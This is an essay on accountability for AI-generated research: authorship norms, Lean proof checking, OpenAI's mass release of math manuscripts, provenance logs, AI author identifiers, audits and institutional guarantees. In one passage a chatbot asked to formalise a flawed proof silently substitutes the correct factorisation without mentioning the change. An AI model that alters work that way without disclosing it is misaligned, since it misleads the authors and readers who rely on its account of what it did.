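Physicists who work at large research facilities in Germany have reached a similar view about dividing responsibility. *Shaping the Digital Future of ErUM Research* (Di Bella, Bürger et al., 2025) reports on a workshop in Aachen for researchers on "universe and matter" (abbreviated ErUM in German). Its 39 authors, who include scientists from several universities and the DESY accelerator centre, wrote it in October 2025 and released it in February 2026. Its recommendations don't bind any experiment.

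The participants took as their guiding principle that "Machines cannot relieve humans of their responsibility." They proposed that:

- a team should share accountability for its results, with each member remaining responsible for their own contribution;
- whoever uses an AI system should check its output and keep the ability to verify results;
- researchers should store the prompts, settings and discussions that shaped AI output as part of their research data;
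- language models should not be authors, and researchers should not rely on them to produce entire texts.

If each author answers only for their own part, the rule about users means that whoever used an agent answers for its analysis. A collaboration's editorial board would then have someone to question about that analysis.

It would not ensure that this person had a good answer. Di Bella and colleagues worry about deskilling and want students to keep learning critical thinking and experimental design, so that they can later take full responsibility for their results. They also concede that it may become harder to verify what each person or system contributed, and that full verification "may ultimately be unattainable". That is hard to reconcile with a duty to check everything an AI system produces. A large collaboration can divide the checking among hundreds of specialists, but most research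 groups have only a few people to do it.

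## Whether one can answer for a claim one cannot check

A scientist who works alone with an AI agent has no colleagues to share the checking with, and may sign a result they cannot assess. Journals still hold the signer accountable. Whether this makes sense depends on how much a person must control and understand to be responsible for a claim.

### The sceptical argument

A sceptic about such signatures could argue as follows:

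1. A person is responsible for something only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Someone who signs an AI-generated result they cannot assess did not control how the AI reached it and does not know whether it is right.
3. Therefore the signer is not responsible for the result, and the signature is only a formality.

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies the first premise to machines that learn. People normally hold an operator responsible for a machine that works as its manual describes, because the manual lets the operator predict and control it. If the machine was built with a flaw, they hold the manufacturer responsible. Matthias argues that neither practice is fair when a machine changes its own rules while in use. One example is a Mars rover that learns from video which ground is easy to cross, then drives into a hole. The operator gave no command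 that sent it there, and the programmer can say that the learning algorithm was suitable and correctly written. Nobody had enough control to take the blame, so there is a responsibility gap.

Requiring a human to approve each decision doesn't always close the responsibility gap. Matthias considers a program that diagnoses lung cancer in rural areas with no experienced pathologist. An expert could verify each diagnosis and take responsibility for it, but a clinic that had such an expert wouldn't need the program. Scientists who have an AI agent do an analysis that nobody on their team can do are in much the same position as a clinic without an expert.

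But a scientist has a kind of control that the rover's operator lacked. The rover was in the hole before anyone could stop it, whereas an agent's result normally enters the literature only when someone decides to publish it. The signer can't tell whether the result is right, but usually knows this. It is fair to blame someone for knowingly publishing a claim they couldn't assess, even if nobody is to blame for the error in it. Matthias thought society could not realistically give up learning machines, but a scientist can decline to publish a paper.

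The argument also treats responsibility as a single thing. Control and knowledge are sensible conditions for blame, but a duty to put things right doesn't require them. A shop that sells a faulty kettle has to take it back even if it didn't make the kettle or know about the fault. The sceptic is right that the signer can't give reasons for the result, but the signature is more than a formality because it can still commit the signer to correcting the paper.

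### Moral crumple zones

Matthias worried that nobody would be responsible when a machine went wrong. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite danger, that people will blame whoever was nearest. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human with little control absorbs the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

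One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. The operators made the accident worse by shutting off pumps that supplied cooling water. But the control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor core, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full and misled them. The plant's managers had also kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with a clogged pipe. Two weeks after the accident, a *Los Angeles Times* headline blamed it primarily on "human error".

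A pilot's position is closer to that of a named author. US regulations make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for a flight, although software now does most of the flying. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 and killed 228 people, the autopilot disconnected when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had to take over. They had less than five minutes to work out what was happening. Elish argues that automation has spread control among many people and machines without spreading responsibility to match.

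Most authors have more time than those pilots had, and can refuse to submit the paper. The comparison better fits a doctoral student whose supervisor picks the agent, sets the deadline and expects the student to vouch for the analysis. If the result is false, the student looks careless, while the supervisor and the agent's developer can both say that users should always verify the output.

Blame doesn't always fall on the operator. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed a computer error rather than the technicians. Elish notes that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. A journal could likewise find out what an agent did before naming a culprit. But readers who discover a false result on the day it appears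 will probably blame the author, since no other name is on the paper.

### Relying on other people's evidence

If people could answer only for claims whose evidence they had examined, few scientists could answer for much. Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that it is often rational to believe something without having evidence for it. If one person has good reasons for a claim, and a second person has good reasons to think that the first does, the second can rationally believe the claim too, even if they could never understand the evidence. Hardwig, who struggled with freshman calculus, believed in relativity on this basis. People who insisted on checking everything themselves would hold cruder and less reliable beliefs.

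Scientists depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig describes a particle physics paper from 1983 with 99 authors. A group of 40 physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data. Many of the authors would not have known how a given number in the paper was calculated. Hardwig thinks we must either accept that people can know things "vicariously", without having the evidence, or conclude that the knowledge belongs to the group, so that each member can say only "we know".

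This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks scientists should never rely on work they can't check. But it only justifies believing a claim, and signing a paper requires more than belief. Hardwig could rationally believe in relativity without being able to answer a physicist's questions about it. Hardwig also held that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. In the 99-author paper, the chain ended with the people who had measured the events. If an AI agent did the analysis, the evidence may be in its files without any person having looked at it.

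Accountability serves four purposes in science. It prompts checks, gives critics someone to question, gets errors corrected, and allocates blame or cost. The kind of trust Hardwig describes can satisfy critics if the signer can refer them to a colleague who knows the answer. It does less to prompt checks, because everyone on a team has a good reason to leave them to someone else. *Epistemic Trust*, a University of Notre Dame page, reports a stricter view, that senior co-authors are partly responsible for a junior colleague's misconduct because they trusted that person blindly, and that scientists should try to assess their colleagues' honesty and competence. Scientists can't judge an AI agent's character, but they can test its competence on problems with known answers.

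### Responsibility for the process

A signer who has run such tests can say, "I can't confirm this particular result, but I chose a method that usually works." Matthias's cancer program shows why this answer is respectable. Its designers deliberately made it more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a cancer. They could defend that choice even though they did not control any single diagnosis.

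Matthias did not think that a good average settles who is responsible. Even when 97% of lifts run close to their best performance, a particular lift can still make mistakes. Similarly, a laboratory that publishes 200 AI-generated claims, each with a 97% chance of being right, should expect about six to be false and won't know which six. A critic who asks about a particular claim deserves a more specific answer than the success rate.

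Holding signers responsible for the process would still achieve much of what journals want. It would prompt them to test an agent before relying on it, and blaming them if they didn't would be fair because they controlled the choice of agent. It could even improve corrections, because a scientist who finds an error should then check which of their other papers the process has affected, whereas responsibility for separate claims only requires them to fix that error. The main weakness is that signers can tell critics why they used the agent, but not why it left out certain data.

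### Taking responsibility without control

People sometimes accept responsibility for things they know they won't control. Someone who guarantees a friend's loan promises to pay if the friend doesn't, and the promise binds them even if they have no say in how the friend spends the money. A guarantor of a scientific paper could make a similar promise about an agent's work. Such a promise answers Matthias's worry about injustice, at least when the guarantor had a real choice, because it is not unfair to hold people to a risk they knowingly accepted.

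A promise of this kind is only as good as the guarantor's ability to keep it. A bank checks that a loan guarantor has money. Similarly, a scientific guarantor needs to be able to correct the paper, which is hard for someone who can't assess it. Suppose a critic writes that the agent used the wrong baseline. A signer who doesn't understand baselines can't tell whether the critic is right, and asking the agent would only produce another opinion they can't assess. They would have to find an independent statistician. A guarantor with money for experts, such as a large laboratory or a company, can therefore make a more credible promise than a lone researcher.

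Guarantees allocate blame and cost well, and they work reasonably well for getting errors corrected if the guarantor can get help. They prompt checks only if the guarantor expects someone to find the errors. They don't help a critic who wants to know the reasons for a claim.

### What authorial warrant requires

Mirończuk's standard of authorial warrant, published in October 2026, is meant to ensure that authors can give reasons for the claims in their own part of the paper. Mirończuk contrasts this with the philosopher Luciano Floridi's account of "distant writing", in which a person designs a literary work, has a model write it, selects from the text, and remains accountable for the finished work. Mirończuk argues that design and final approval are not enough in science when a model's output has shaped the claims.

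Mirończuk distinguishes routine delegation, such as formatting or language editing, from cognitive delegation, in which a researcher uses a model's output as a basis for deciding what to claim or how to support it. The same task can be either. Asking a model for a list of possible references is routine if the researcher assesses each source and doesn't assume the list is complete, but cognitive if the researcher lets the model decide which sources matter. Cognitive delegation is acceptable as long as the researcher evaluates the output suitably and can defend the resulting claims without simply appealing to the model.

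Suppose an agent drops eight patients from a trial as outliers, and this makes the result statistically significant. An author with warrant for the result could explain why the agent dropped them, for instance because the laboratory had contaminated their blood samples. The author need not have found the contamination or be able to write the agent's code. An author who can say only that the agent flagged the patients lacks warrant, even if excluding them was correct.

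Authors may find it easier to keep this understanding if they think about a problem before giving it to a model. In an experiment Mirończuk cites, people who came up with their own ideas before using ChatGPT to develop them did best on a later task without it. The tasks involved creative problem-solving, so the result may not apply to research.

### Whether warrant demands too much

If warrant had to cover the whole paper, many ordinary co-authors would lack it. Mirończuk avoids this problem by adopting local responsibility, one of the options Levy considered. A surgeon on a clinical trial has to be able to defend the surgery, and a statistician the statistics. Most of the 99 physicists could presumably meet this requirement. A co-author who ran a standard test without knowing its assumptions could not, but it is reasonable to ask them to learn those assumptions.

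Local warrant leaves it unclear who must defend the paper's main conclusion, which may depend on everyone's work. *Collaborative Research, Scientific Communities, and the Social Diffusion of Trustworthiness* argues that the trustworthiness of individual members does not determine the trustworthiness of the group. A surgeon and a statistician might each do their part well but misunderstand how the other defined a complication. At least one author therefore needs to understand how the parts fit together, even if nobody understands every part in detail.

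The standard is most demanding for a scientist who works alone with an agent. Without co-authors, every claim is part of that scientist's own contribution, so the scientist needs justification for all of them. Replacing a statistician with an agent increases what the remaining author has to understand, because the statistician could have answered a critic's questions. This will seem harsh to scientists who turned to an agent because they lacked the expertise.

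### Judgements that nobody owns

Tracing every decision in a long project may be impractical. *When No One Owns the Judgment*, a September 2026 position paper, recommends that institutions concentrate on the important ones. It calls a judgement "unowned" when AI has shaped it and no accountable person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. This can happen even if a human typed every word, as when a reviewer writes a report but takes its main objection from a model and cannot defend it. A reviewer who checks a model's objection against the manuscript before adopting it would make it their own.

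The proposed remedy is a set of ownership checkpoints, at which a named person must be able to explain a judgement, endorse it, respond to challenges and take responsibility for correcting it. In peer review, the checkpoints might cover a paper's novelty, its weaknesses and the final recommendation. In a drug trial, they could cover the choice of main outcome, the exclusion of patients and the conclusion about safety. Checkpoints are more manageable than requiring an author to account for every prompt.

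Checkpoints could become a formality, since a person can claim to own a judgement they don't understand. Better records wouldn't prevent this, because a log can show that a person accepted an agent's suggestion but not whether they understood it. Logs may also lead people to hide their AI use. The position paper cites interviews in Chinese newsrooms, where journalists were often reluctant to discuss it because colleagues might think them lazy. Scientists who expect the same reaction have reason to avoid any system that keeps logs.

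### A proof and a laboratory result

Requiring full understanding would keep some true results out of the literature. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released proofs for many open problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain problems. The next day, Aaronson wrote in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs yet. His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for many years, but she found the paper on it impossible to read without AI help. However, the proof of the conjecture came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks each step of a formal proof.

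Suppose a mathematician signs a paper presenting such a proof without understanding the proof. They can still make sure that the statement Lean checked is the theorem the paper announces, which is usually much easier than following the proof. They then have a good answer for a critic who asks whether the theorem is true, and the critic can rerun the check. But the mathematician can't explain why the theorem is true or say whether the method would work on a related problem.

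Suppose a biologist signs an agent's laboratory analysis. The agent had robots test 300 compounds, discarded 40 readings as faulty, and reported that one compound blocks an enzyme. The biologist can't follow the statistics, and the robots used up the samples. The agent's log lists the discarded readings but doesn't establish that they were faulty. The result could also be due to chance. If nearly all the compounds are useless and each test has a 1% chance of flagging a useless one, 300 tests will produce about three false hits on average.

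The biologist may well understand more of their paper than the mathematician does of theirs, since the biologist knows what the enzyme does and why blocking it matters. But the mathematician's signature is better evidence that the claim is true, because an independent check supports it. The mathematician can also correct the most likely mistake, a mismatch between the formal statement and the theorem in the paper. The biologist would have to rely on the agent to determine whether an alleged mistake was real.

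Mirończuk's standard seems to support the same ranking. The mathematician can defend the theorem without relying on the model that wrote the proof, so they have warrant for saying that the theorem is true, but not for saying how the proof works or what is original about it. An honest mathematician would leave those last two claims out of the paper.

The biologist could do better without learning any statistics, by paying another laboratory to retest the one compound. If the second test is independent and equally strict, the expected number of false hits falls from three to 0.03. The biologist still couldn't defend the discarded readings, but the claim that the compound works would depend on them much less.

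Both signers can also answer for their choice of problem. In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap*, Braverman (2026) urges mathematicians to ask what they want to happen to mathematics instead of waiting to find out. Part of the work is attributable to a human who chooses a problem because it matters, though this won't satisfy a critic who doubts the answer.

### Testing whether authors understand

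Theoretical computer scientists have begun to test whether authors understand their papers. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, from the Symposium on Theory of Computing, says that people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field. The organisers worry that such authors will give talks and be unable to answer basic questions. For the 2027 conference they adopted several rules, which they describe as experiments:

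- Each author may appear on at most five submissions.
- Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, partly because authors "should be willing to stand behind their work".
- Every submission needs a video in which at least one author explains the paper.

Despite the cap, STOC lists 1,665 submissions, about twice as many as in each of the two previous years. The organisers had expected 1,200 to 1,600, or perhaps many more without new rules, and the total might have been even higher without the cap. A limit of five makes it easier for an author to understand everything they submit, but it doesn't ensure that they do.

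The video is a more direct test. Under STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, it should last 20 to 30 minutes and explain the main results, the ideas behind the proofs and the main technical difficulties. A listed author must present it and be visible on screen. AI may help with the slides and the talk's organisation, but the explanation should reflect the authors' own understanding.

An author could still read out an AI-written script, and a confident reader might pass because nobody can interrupt a recording. Not all AI coaching is cheating, however, since an author who has a model explain the proof until they understand it has gained the warrant they lacked. Live questions would distinguish this author from one who had memorised a script, but a video may not. Because only one author has to appear, the video also gives no evidence of what the others understand.

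Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but STOC allows them to reject a paper solely because of a poor talk. This gives authors a strong reason to prepare, although it could hurt people who understand their work but present it badly. Watching every video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is feasible, but if three members watched each video, each member would need 17 to 25 hours. The conference will announce its decisions in February 2027, so there is no evidence yet on whether the videos help.

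Another proposal, quoted in Fortnow's *How Will We Judge?* (2026), comes from a group of theory faculty who ask hiring departments to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones. Candidates would choose the three. Departments would then examine more thoroughly than they used to how well candidates understand the works under consideration, for example through a "chalk talk" at the blackboard.

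Without slides or a recording, a candidate should find it much harder to fake understanding. The three-paper limit also reduces the reward for publishing dozens of AI-generated papers. But a candidate would naturally pick the three papers they understand best, so a good performance wouldn't show that they could answer for the rest. The proposal also favours older candidates, who can submit as many papers from before July 2026 as they like.

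Fortnow thinks departments could reasonably follow these guidelines, but doubts that other evidence will help them much. If committees use AI disclosures to judge candidates, candidates will word them carefully and perhaps misleadingly. Many recommendation letters also now seem to be AI-generated. Fortnow suggests that an AI interviewer could test how well candidates understand their research, but suspects that departments would be uncomfortable using one.

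Mirończuk also proposes questioning authors live, without help from a model, but acknowledges that nobody has yet shown that this measures warrant accurately or fairly. Researchers could start by questioning people about papers they wrote before AI could prove theorems. If many of them failed, that would mean either that the test is too hard or that human co-authors understand less of their own work than journals assume.

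## Alternatives to individual sign-off

Journals that doubt whether authors understand their papers could look for assurance somewhere other than the authors' signatures. A computer could check the reasoning, for example, or a company could promise to put mistakes right. People have used some of these alternatives for years, but others are only proposals:

| Alternative | What people have tried | What remains a proposal |
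|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | Proofs of many theorems, by humans and by AI | Checking all AI-generated mathematics as far as possible |
| Provenance records | Detailed logs in some individual studies | A common set of fields for research that uses AI |
| Identifiers for AI authors | An early prototype | Adoption by publishers and databases |
| Automated screening | Reference checks at some journals and conferences | Checks on every submission |
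| Audits and replication | Rerunning authors' code, repeating published experiments | Random audits of AI-generated papers |
| Institutional guarantor | A company answering for its model's papers | A formal guarantee backed by insurance or a bond |

### What a proof checker guarantees

Lean is a programming language in which mathematicians write theorems and proofs so precisely that a small core program, called the kernel, can check every step. If the kernel accepts a proof, the conclusion follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions in the code. Lean's chief architect, de Moura (2026), notes in *Lean* that people can also export a proof and check it independently. Machine checking is valuable because no mathematician can personally verify every result, which the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck".

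The guarantee has some technical gaps. Lean lets a programmer write "sorry" in place of a missing step, and noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* warns that one "sorry" in a lemma lets Lean accept everything built on that lemma. Lean's kernel can also contain bugs. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a recent soundness bug, which could have let Lean accept a false proof. A careful user can search for "sorry" and run a second checker without understanding the mathematics.

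Checking that the formal statement matches the paper's claim takes more expertise. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. Xena's post gives a Lean version that looks right but is false, because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any attempted proof of this version. A formal statement that is true but weaker than the paper's claim is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a proof of it without warning.

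An expert can usually compare the two statements easily, but not always. According to Xena, a Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently depends on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Lean's standard library. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The blogger has not met anyone who claims to have carefully checked the most intricate of these definitions. Running the check can also be difficult. When Anthropic asked the blogger to look at its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the blogger's computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic had to lend a machine with 96 processor cores.

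Even if the statements match, Lean hasn't checked the proof that people read. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a true claim about a polynomial with a faulty proof:

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The faulty proof factorised the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative between −1 and 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factorisation without mentioning the change, and Lean accepted the result. An author could have taken this as proof that the original argument was sound.

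Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's 2026 proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the paper bounds a function's derivatives up to order m using another function's derivatives up to order m + 4. The closest theorem in the Lean code needs derivatives up to order m + 5, so it is weaker. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper's lemma is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code establishes the main theorem. But a mathematician who used the lemma would be relying on a result Lean had not checked.

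A paper can also claim more than the theorem Lean checked. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six manuscripts claiming that a space can have the topology of a four-dimensional sphere but a different smooth structure. One such space would disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that, according to a public build report, Lean accepted a proof of one counterexample. But the manuscripts claim that infinitely many such spaces exist.

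Lean does one of the four jobs of accountability, checking, extremely well for whatever it covers, but it doesn't provide anyone to explain the method, correct a misleading abstract or bear the consequences of a mistake. It is also of little use in most of science. It could verify that a recommended dose follows from a set of equations, but not that anyone measured the patients' blood correctly.

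### The Kepler conjecture

Long before generative AI, mathematicians had a proof that referees could not fully check. In 1998 Thomas Hales, with help from his student Samuel Ferguson, announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of equal spheres fills more of space than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges (about 74%). The proof combined roughly 300 pages of text with about three gigabytes of programs and data. The *Annals of Mathematics* gave it to 12 referees, who reported after several years that they were 99% certain it was correct but could not certify all the computer calculations. The journal published it in 2005.

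Hales then led a project to turn the whole proof into code for two other proof checkers, HOL Light and Isabelle. The team finished in 2014 and published its account in 2017, with 22 authors. The theorem it proved is short. For any packing of balls of radius 1, there is a constant c such that for every distance r of at least 1,

number of ball centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

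The second term becomes negligible compared with the first as r grows, which leaves a density of π/√18, or about 74%. A mathematician who has never used HOL Light can recognize this as Kepler's conjecture.

The case shows that machine checking can resolve a doubt that 12 experts could not. But Hales and his colleagues knew their proof thoroughly and spent years turning it into code. They could answer for it both before and after the machine checked it. The case therefore supports machine checking in addition to human authors more than it supports publishing a proof that nobody understands.

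### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

OpenAI did this on 6 October 2026, when it posted 722 manuscripts with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematics problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that an unreleased model produced them after the company gave it about 4,000 problems. Each result took, on average, computing effort equivalent to about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

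About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a guide to the computer science papers, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues".

Less than a day later, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts, none of which had Lean code, because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that the company revised 14 other manuscripts, repairing proofs and correcting statements. A wrong sign is the sort of mistake that stops a proof from passing in Lean, so the withdrawals are a good argument for formalisation. They can't be used to estimate the error rate among the roughly 400 manuscripts without code, because few people could have read many of those by then.

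The manuscripts with code need care too. Xena reports that about 38 of 290 theorems with Lean code have code that doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its main Lean theorem is only a corollary from the paper. A reader who saw "Lean" beside the title could easily have assumed that the code proved the conjecture, although OpenAI said only that the code accompanied the papers.

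### Who answered for the papers

OpenAI took responsibility for the manuscripts as a company. Its announcement lists "OpenAI" as the author. A spokesperson said OpenAI welcomed scrutiny, would correct errors promptly and would withdraw papers it could not fix, and compared this to how other research manuscripts improve.

This departs from a norm described in AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), under which a mathematics paper's authors understand its argument, have verified it themselves and take full responsibility for it. AGMAI, an advisory group of nine scholars that works independently of AI companies, had consulted the profession before the release and received over 600 replies. For results that no human understands, it recommends that the AI company take responsibility for ensuring that people come to understand them and help pay for that work, while existing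 nonprofit institutions decide who gets the money. OpenAI has promised to fund workshops, conferences and special programmes. OpenAI consulted AGMAI, but the group states that each company remains responsible for its own decisions.

As a guarantor, OpenAI corrected errors quickly. It withdrew the three manuscripts in less than a day, while journals typically take many months to retract a flagged paper. It was much less able to provide someone critics could question. If a mathematician had asked why a proof used a particular construction, perhaps nobody at the company could have answered without asking a model. The mathematicians advising OpenAI called the release "the beginning, not the completion" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*).

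Much of the checking also fell to people who had not agreed to do it. A group of professional mathematicians complained that nobody had asked for this work, called the mass release a display of power and urged colleagues to stop collaborating with OpenAI. 金融界 reports that the Fields medallist Terence Tao reposted the group's statement. The complaint about unwanted work seems too strong where the results are correct, since mathematicians had wanted the answers for decades. It is fairer for the unformalised papers, because OpenAI could have had its model formalise more of them before publishing.

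Other companies involve humans earlier. Mathematicians at Axiom pair its machine-checked proofs with their own explanations, and some of the resulting papers have appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to Axios' *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals* (2026). This is slower, but it gives readers a reliable check and someone to ask. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026), from an October meeting of 32 mathematicians, similarly recommends that formal proof "supplement existing mathematical practice". In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) support a large formalisation effort but are deeply concerned by calls to formalise everything as fast as possible.

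### Records that let an outsider retrace the work

Laboratory results have no equivalent of Lean, so critics depend more on a provenance record. Take the biologist from the earlier example, whose agent tested 300 compounds, discarded 40 readings and reported one that blocks an enzyme. To reconstruct that result, an outsider would need:

1. every reading, including the 40 discarded ones, with the instrument settings;
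2. the names, versions and settings of the AI model and other software;
3. the instructions and data the agent received;
4. the code it ran and the output, including analyses it tried and abandoned;
5. each decision a person made, and what that person looked at first.

Researchers are probably most tempted to leave abandoned analyses out of the record. Suppose the agent tried 20 independent ways of analysing a compound that does nothing, each with a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the record contains only the analysis that found an effect, an outsider can repeat it perfectly and still reach the wrong conclusion.

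AGMAI asks AI companies for similar information about mathematics, including how many problems of comparable difficulty a model failed to solve. OpenAI's model made no publishable progress on roughly 3,600 of its 4,000 problems. If it had written a convincing but wrong proof for 1% of those 3,600, the release would have included 36 false solutions. The number of attempts therefore matters for any proof that Lean hasn't checked. AGMAI also asks for the prompts and a summary of the model's reasoning for every result. OpenAI published statistics on its attempts, estimates of computing effort and ten summaries of reasoning.

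*Disclosure is not documentation*, the August 2026 proposal for fuller records, matches the amount of detail to the risk. An author who used AI only to polish the language would record the tool, the purpose and how a person checked the result. An author who used it for coding, analysis or drafting would add the model version, dates, prompts, type of input, and which outputs they accepted, changed or rejected. The paper supplies templates and a log of its own use of AI. It does not test the templates, so nobody knows whether authors would fill them in accurately or an outsider could reconstruct a study from them.

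The proposal also lets authors redact a record or keep it private if it contains patients' details or a confidential manuscript. This is necessary in medicine, but it prevents ordinary critics from seeing the evidence. Someone independent would need access to it, as an auditor has to a company's accounts.

Even a complete record might not let anyone rerun the work. The same prompt can produce a different answer, and the developer may have withdrawn the model or, as with OpenAI's mathematics model, never released it. A record is most useful for finding when an error entered a study and which other results it affected. This helps people correct the error and can help investigators decide who was at fault. A record does little to prompt checks unless someone is likely to read it, and an agent can fill a log much faster than a person can read one.

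### Linking an AI author to its operator

A critic with questions about a log needs to know whose agent produced it. *AICID*, the July 2026 proposal, would give each AI author a permanent identification number with a public record of its model, version and creation date. The operator would have to log in with an ORCID, the identifier many researchers already use, and the public record would link to that ORCID. A journal that received a paper from an AI author could use the number to find a human to contact. Databases could use the number to separate AI authors from people.

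The proposal describes a project in which an AI identity published more than a dozen papers, collected citations and received an editor's invitation to review a manuscript. If the identity had carried an AICID, the editor would have known that it was an AI and who ran it.

AICID so far exists only as an alpha version. Its main weakness is that someone who wants to pass off AI work as human has no reason to register. Operators may also keep the same number when they change to a new model, so one AICID could cover systems of very different reliability. The link shows who operated the agent but not whether that person checked anything. AICID helps critics find someone to question and institutions decide whom to blame, but only if the operator registers. It also works only for journals willing to record AI contributors in some form, and most currently bar them as authors.

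### Screening at submission

Automated checks depend less on an author's honesty than individual sign-off does. When a manuscript arrives, software can look up its references and send the doubtful ones to an editor, much as BERA's journals already do. Russinovich and colleagues estimated a cost of four cents a paper. At that rate, scanning the 42,000 manuscripts that arXiv received in October 2026 would cost about $1,700.

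Dealing with the false alarms would take far more work. The most sensitive tool that Badalova and Mayr tested would wrongly flag about 26 references in a paper with 51 genuine ones. A journal could reduce its own work by returning the list of flagged references to the authors, who should be doing the checking anyway, and asking them for a link or a copy of each source.

Software can also check some numbers. If 20 people each give a whole-number score, their average must be a multiple of 0.05, so a paper that reports 3.47 contains a mistake. Psychologists have used this test on published papers for about a decade. But if an AI system invents a complete dataset, the averages calculated from it will pass.

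One purpose of accountability is to make authors check their work, and screening software does this better than a threat of punishment. Authors who know that a journal will scan their references have a reason to scan them first. Screening also catches some errors before anyone relies on the paper. But the software can't respond to criticism of the paper, and a journal that advertises its screening may encourage authors to do only the checks that the software does.

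### An institution that pays for mistakes

A laboratory, university or company could promise to take responsibility for a paper in place of an individual. It would have to correct errors, find an expert to reply to critics and compensate people who lost money by relying on a defective result. Institutions already bear some of these costs, as Dana-Farber did when it paid $15 million over misrepresented research. But that settlement came after a whistleblower found the problems on his own time, and an institution that guaranteed its papers would need a more regular way to find such problems.

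Random audits are one possibility. Some economics journals already have staff rerun authors' code before publication, though this tests only whether the code produces the published numbers. Suppose a laboratory publishes 200 AI-generated claims a year, six of them false, and independent auditors examine 20 at random. They have a 47% chance of picking at least one false claim. If they recognise only a third of the false claims they examine, about as often as the physicians noticed flawed AI drafts, their chance of catching at least one falls to about 18%.

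Replication is slower but can detect false claims that look sound. In 2015, a large collaboration of psychologists reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. Statistically significant results appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the replications. All of the original papers had human authors who had presumably stood behind them. A funder could set aside part of each grant to repeat a random sample of AI-generated results. This would cost much more than auditing the code but would provide better evidence.

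The laboratory could also deposit a bond that it loses when auditors find a serious defect. The amount matters, because auditors see only some of the papers. If each false claim costs other scientists $20,000 in wasted work, and the laboratory has a 1 in 10 chance of getting caught, it should lose

$20,000 ÷ 0.1 = $200,000

for each false claim that auditors find. Anything less makes it cheaper to publish carelessly and pay up occasionally. Small universities might not be able to afford a bond of this size, so they would need insurance.

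An insurer that covered the full $20,000 for each of the six false claims would have to charge at least $120,000 a year. A laboratory that halved its error rate could save $60,000, which is a good reason to check its claims. But the insurer would need audits to know the error rate. Without them, careful and careless laboratories would pay the same premium, and neither would gain by improving. EU law already requires arrangements, such as insurance, to compensate people injured in clinical trials. Nobody seems to offer similar cover for false claims in AI-generated papers.

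The hardest part of offering a guarantee may be deciding what counts as a defect. Good studies sometimes reach false conclusions by chance, and a laboratory that had to pay for every false conclusion would avoid risky questions. A fair guarantee would cover only failures that auditors can establish, such as invented data or code that doesn't produce the published results. It would leave out many wrong interpretations, which AI agents are rather prone to.

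An institution also has reasons to hide its mistakes, especially if a bond or premium depends on them, so auditors would need to work for someone else, perhaps the funder. If nobody is personally responsible, each employee can assume that another department has checked the paper. An institution is well suited to bearing costs and paying for corrections, but it still has to assign people to check papers and answer questions.

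### The case for a named person

In *The Human Guarantee*, an open letter published in November 2026, 36 early-career geoscientists defend the link between signing a paper and taking responsibility for it (Zaccagnino, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). They want every author to accept responsibility for their own contribution and help resolve questions about the paper. They think AI can help with coding, translation and finding patterns in data, but they worry that authors will lend credibility to claims they can't defend.

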